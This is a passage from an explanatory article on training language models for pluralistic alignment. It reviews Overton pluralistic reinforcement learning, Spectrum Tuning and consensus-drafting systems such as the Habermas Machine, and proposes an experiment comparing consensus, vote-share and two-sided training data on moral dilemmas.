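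Training on vote shares aims at the distributional form, with a group of models in place of the population. DEBATunE aims at the steerable form, and a two-sided response aims at the Overton form. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that success at one form is not evidence of success at another. The Overton form is probably the most useful for someone who asks for advice once, because a single response shows the disagreement.

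In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train directly for this form. Their data pairs each everyday situation with at least five perspectives, most of them written by a model and then reviewed by people. The two main parts of the reward are coverage, the fraction of the listed perspectives that the response includes, and uniqueness, the fraction of the response's own perspectives that are distinct. A response that offers four perspectives, two of them near-duplicates of each other, and covers three of the five on the list has a coverage of 0.6 and a uniqueness of 0.75.

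Training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average coverage score from 16.6 to 46.7, while asking the untrained model for several perspectives gave 27.2. The reward has the opposite effect to a consensus reward, which gives no credit for a second answer. But it gives every listed perspective equal weight, so it doesn't teach the model which objections are strong. The list also serves as a kind of answer key. A developer could build one from the agents' transcripts, but it would contain only what the agents had thought of.

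For the steerable form, *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning on explanations written by people or models, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Reinforcement learning worked best. It needs labeled examples of what each perspective would say, which are easier to get than correct answers to the dilemmas themselves.

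*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a model for the distributional form on more than 40 sources of data with many valid answers, such as opinion surveys. The model is given a description of the task and then predicts a series of answers in random order. Because the next answer is uncertain, the model does best by giving each possible answer its true probability. The training makes only one pass through the data, because repetition would make the model more likely to memorize particular answers.

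The table shows how far three versions of each model were from people's answers to questions outside the training data, where 0 is a perfect match. The pretrained version has had no fine-tuning, and the model's developer trained the assistant version to follow instructions.

| Model and questions | Pretrained | Assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B, international opinion surveys | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
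| Qwen 14B, international opinion surveys | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 8B, international opinion surveys | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 12B, British political questions | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Qwen 14B, British political questions | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Llama 8B, British political questions | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning did about as well as the pretrained models or somewhat better, while the assistant versions were much further from people in every row. The agents in these discussions are usually assistants, so much of the disagreement that a method tries to preserve may be gone before the first vote. However, the Spectrum Tuning models generally did worse than assistants on tests of general ability.

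### Agreement among people

Consensus can also be a reasonable target if it is consensus among people. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups in the United Kingdom to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters used these opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might support. A second model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and a formula used those predictions to select one draft.

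The choice of formula for combining people's predicted agreement is a moral one. Suppose four people's predicted agreement is 6, 6, 6 and 2 for one statement and 5, 5, 5 and 4 for another. The first statement has the higher average, 5 against 4.75, but the second is better for the person who agrees least. In the experiments, the choice between such formulas made no reliable difference to people's ratings.

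Participants preferred the winning statements to those of ordinary prompted models more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result, which suggests that the statements depended on what people had written.

The Habermas Machine, a later system, added a round of criticism. The 5,734 participants in Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, preferred its statements to those of human mediators. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the first drafts reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their size, and the revised versions gave the minority extra weight. MACA does the reverse when it trains a model to avoid the minority's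 responses.

These systems train a model to draft a statement for whichever people are present, who can then reject it, rather than to hold the group's opinion. Developers can therefore test whether people accept the statement, a check that a vote among models lacks, although people can agree on something wrong. The method is limited in the nurse's case because she can't ask the wife and daughters without revealing the secret. A hospital could still ask nurses, patients and families what its general policy should be.

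### A test that a developer could run

No published study seems to have compared these kinds of training data on the same moral discussions. A developer could run this comparison fairly cheaply by having a group of models discuss a few thousand dilemmas and some clear cases, saving every vote and response, and training three copies of the same model, one on each kind of data.

| Version | What it would learn from for the nurse's question |
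|---|---|
| Consensus label | Final responses that match the label, all recommending secrecy |
| Vote shares | All five first-round responses, three for secrecy and two for telling the family |
| Two-sided transcript | One response with the best case for each side, a recommendation and a note that the case is close |

The versions should train on about the same amount of text. A fourth version could train on two-sided responses that a single model wrote without discussion, to show whether the discussion adds anything.

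The developer would first measure how lopsided each model's answers are on new dilemmas. With 100 answers to each question, the standard error for a 60/40 split is about five points, small enough to distinguish that split from 92/8. The developer could then compare the splits with the first votes of a new group of agents and, separately, with human judgments such as those Russo and colleagues collected. If the splits matched the agents' votes closely but the human judgments poorly, the method would have preserved the wrong disagreement, that of the agents rather than of people.

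People who don't know which model wrote each response should also read the responses one at a time. They could note whether each one gives the best argument against its own recommendation, says how close the case is, and would help someone who has to act. The developer should also swap the order of the options and retell each case from the other party's side to see whether the verdict changes.

Mathematics problems would be a useful check. Samanta and colleagues found that consensus labels worked about as well as correct answers on these problems, so the consensus version should be the most accurate. On moral questions, it should give the most lopsided answers. The vote-share version should stay closest to the original split but give one-sided responses. The two-sided version should do best with the readers.

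Each of these predictions could fail. The two-sided model might call even the torture of animals a close case, which would mean it had learned to repeat a phrase rather than to judge which cases are close. If the consensus version were no more lopsided than the others, even after several cycles of training, there would be much less reason to avoid consensus labels.
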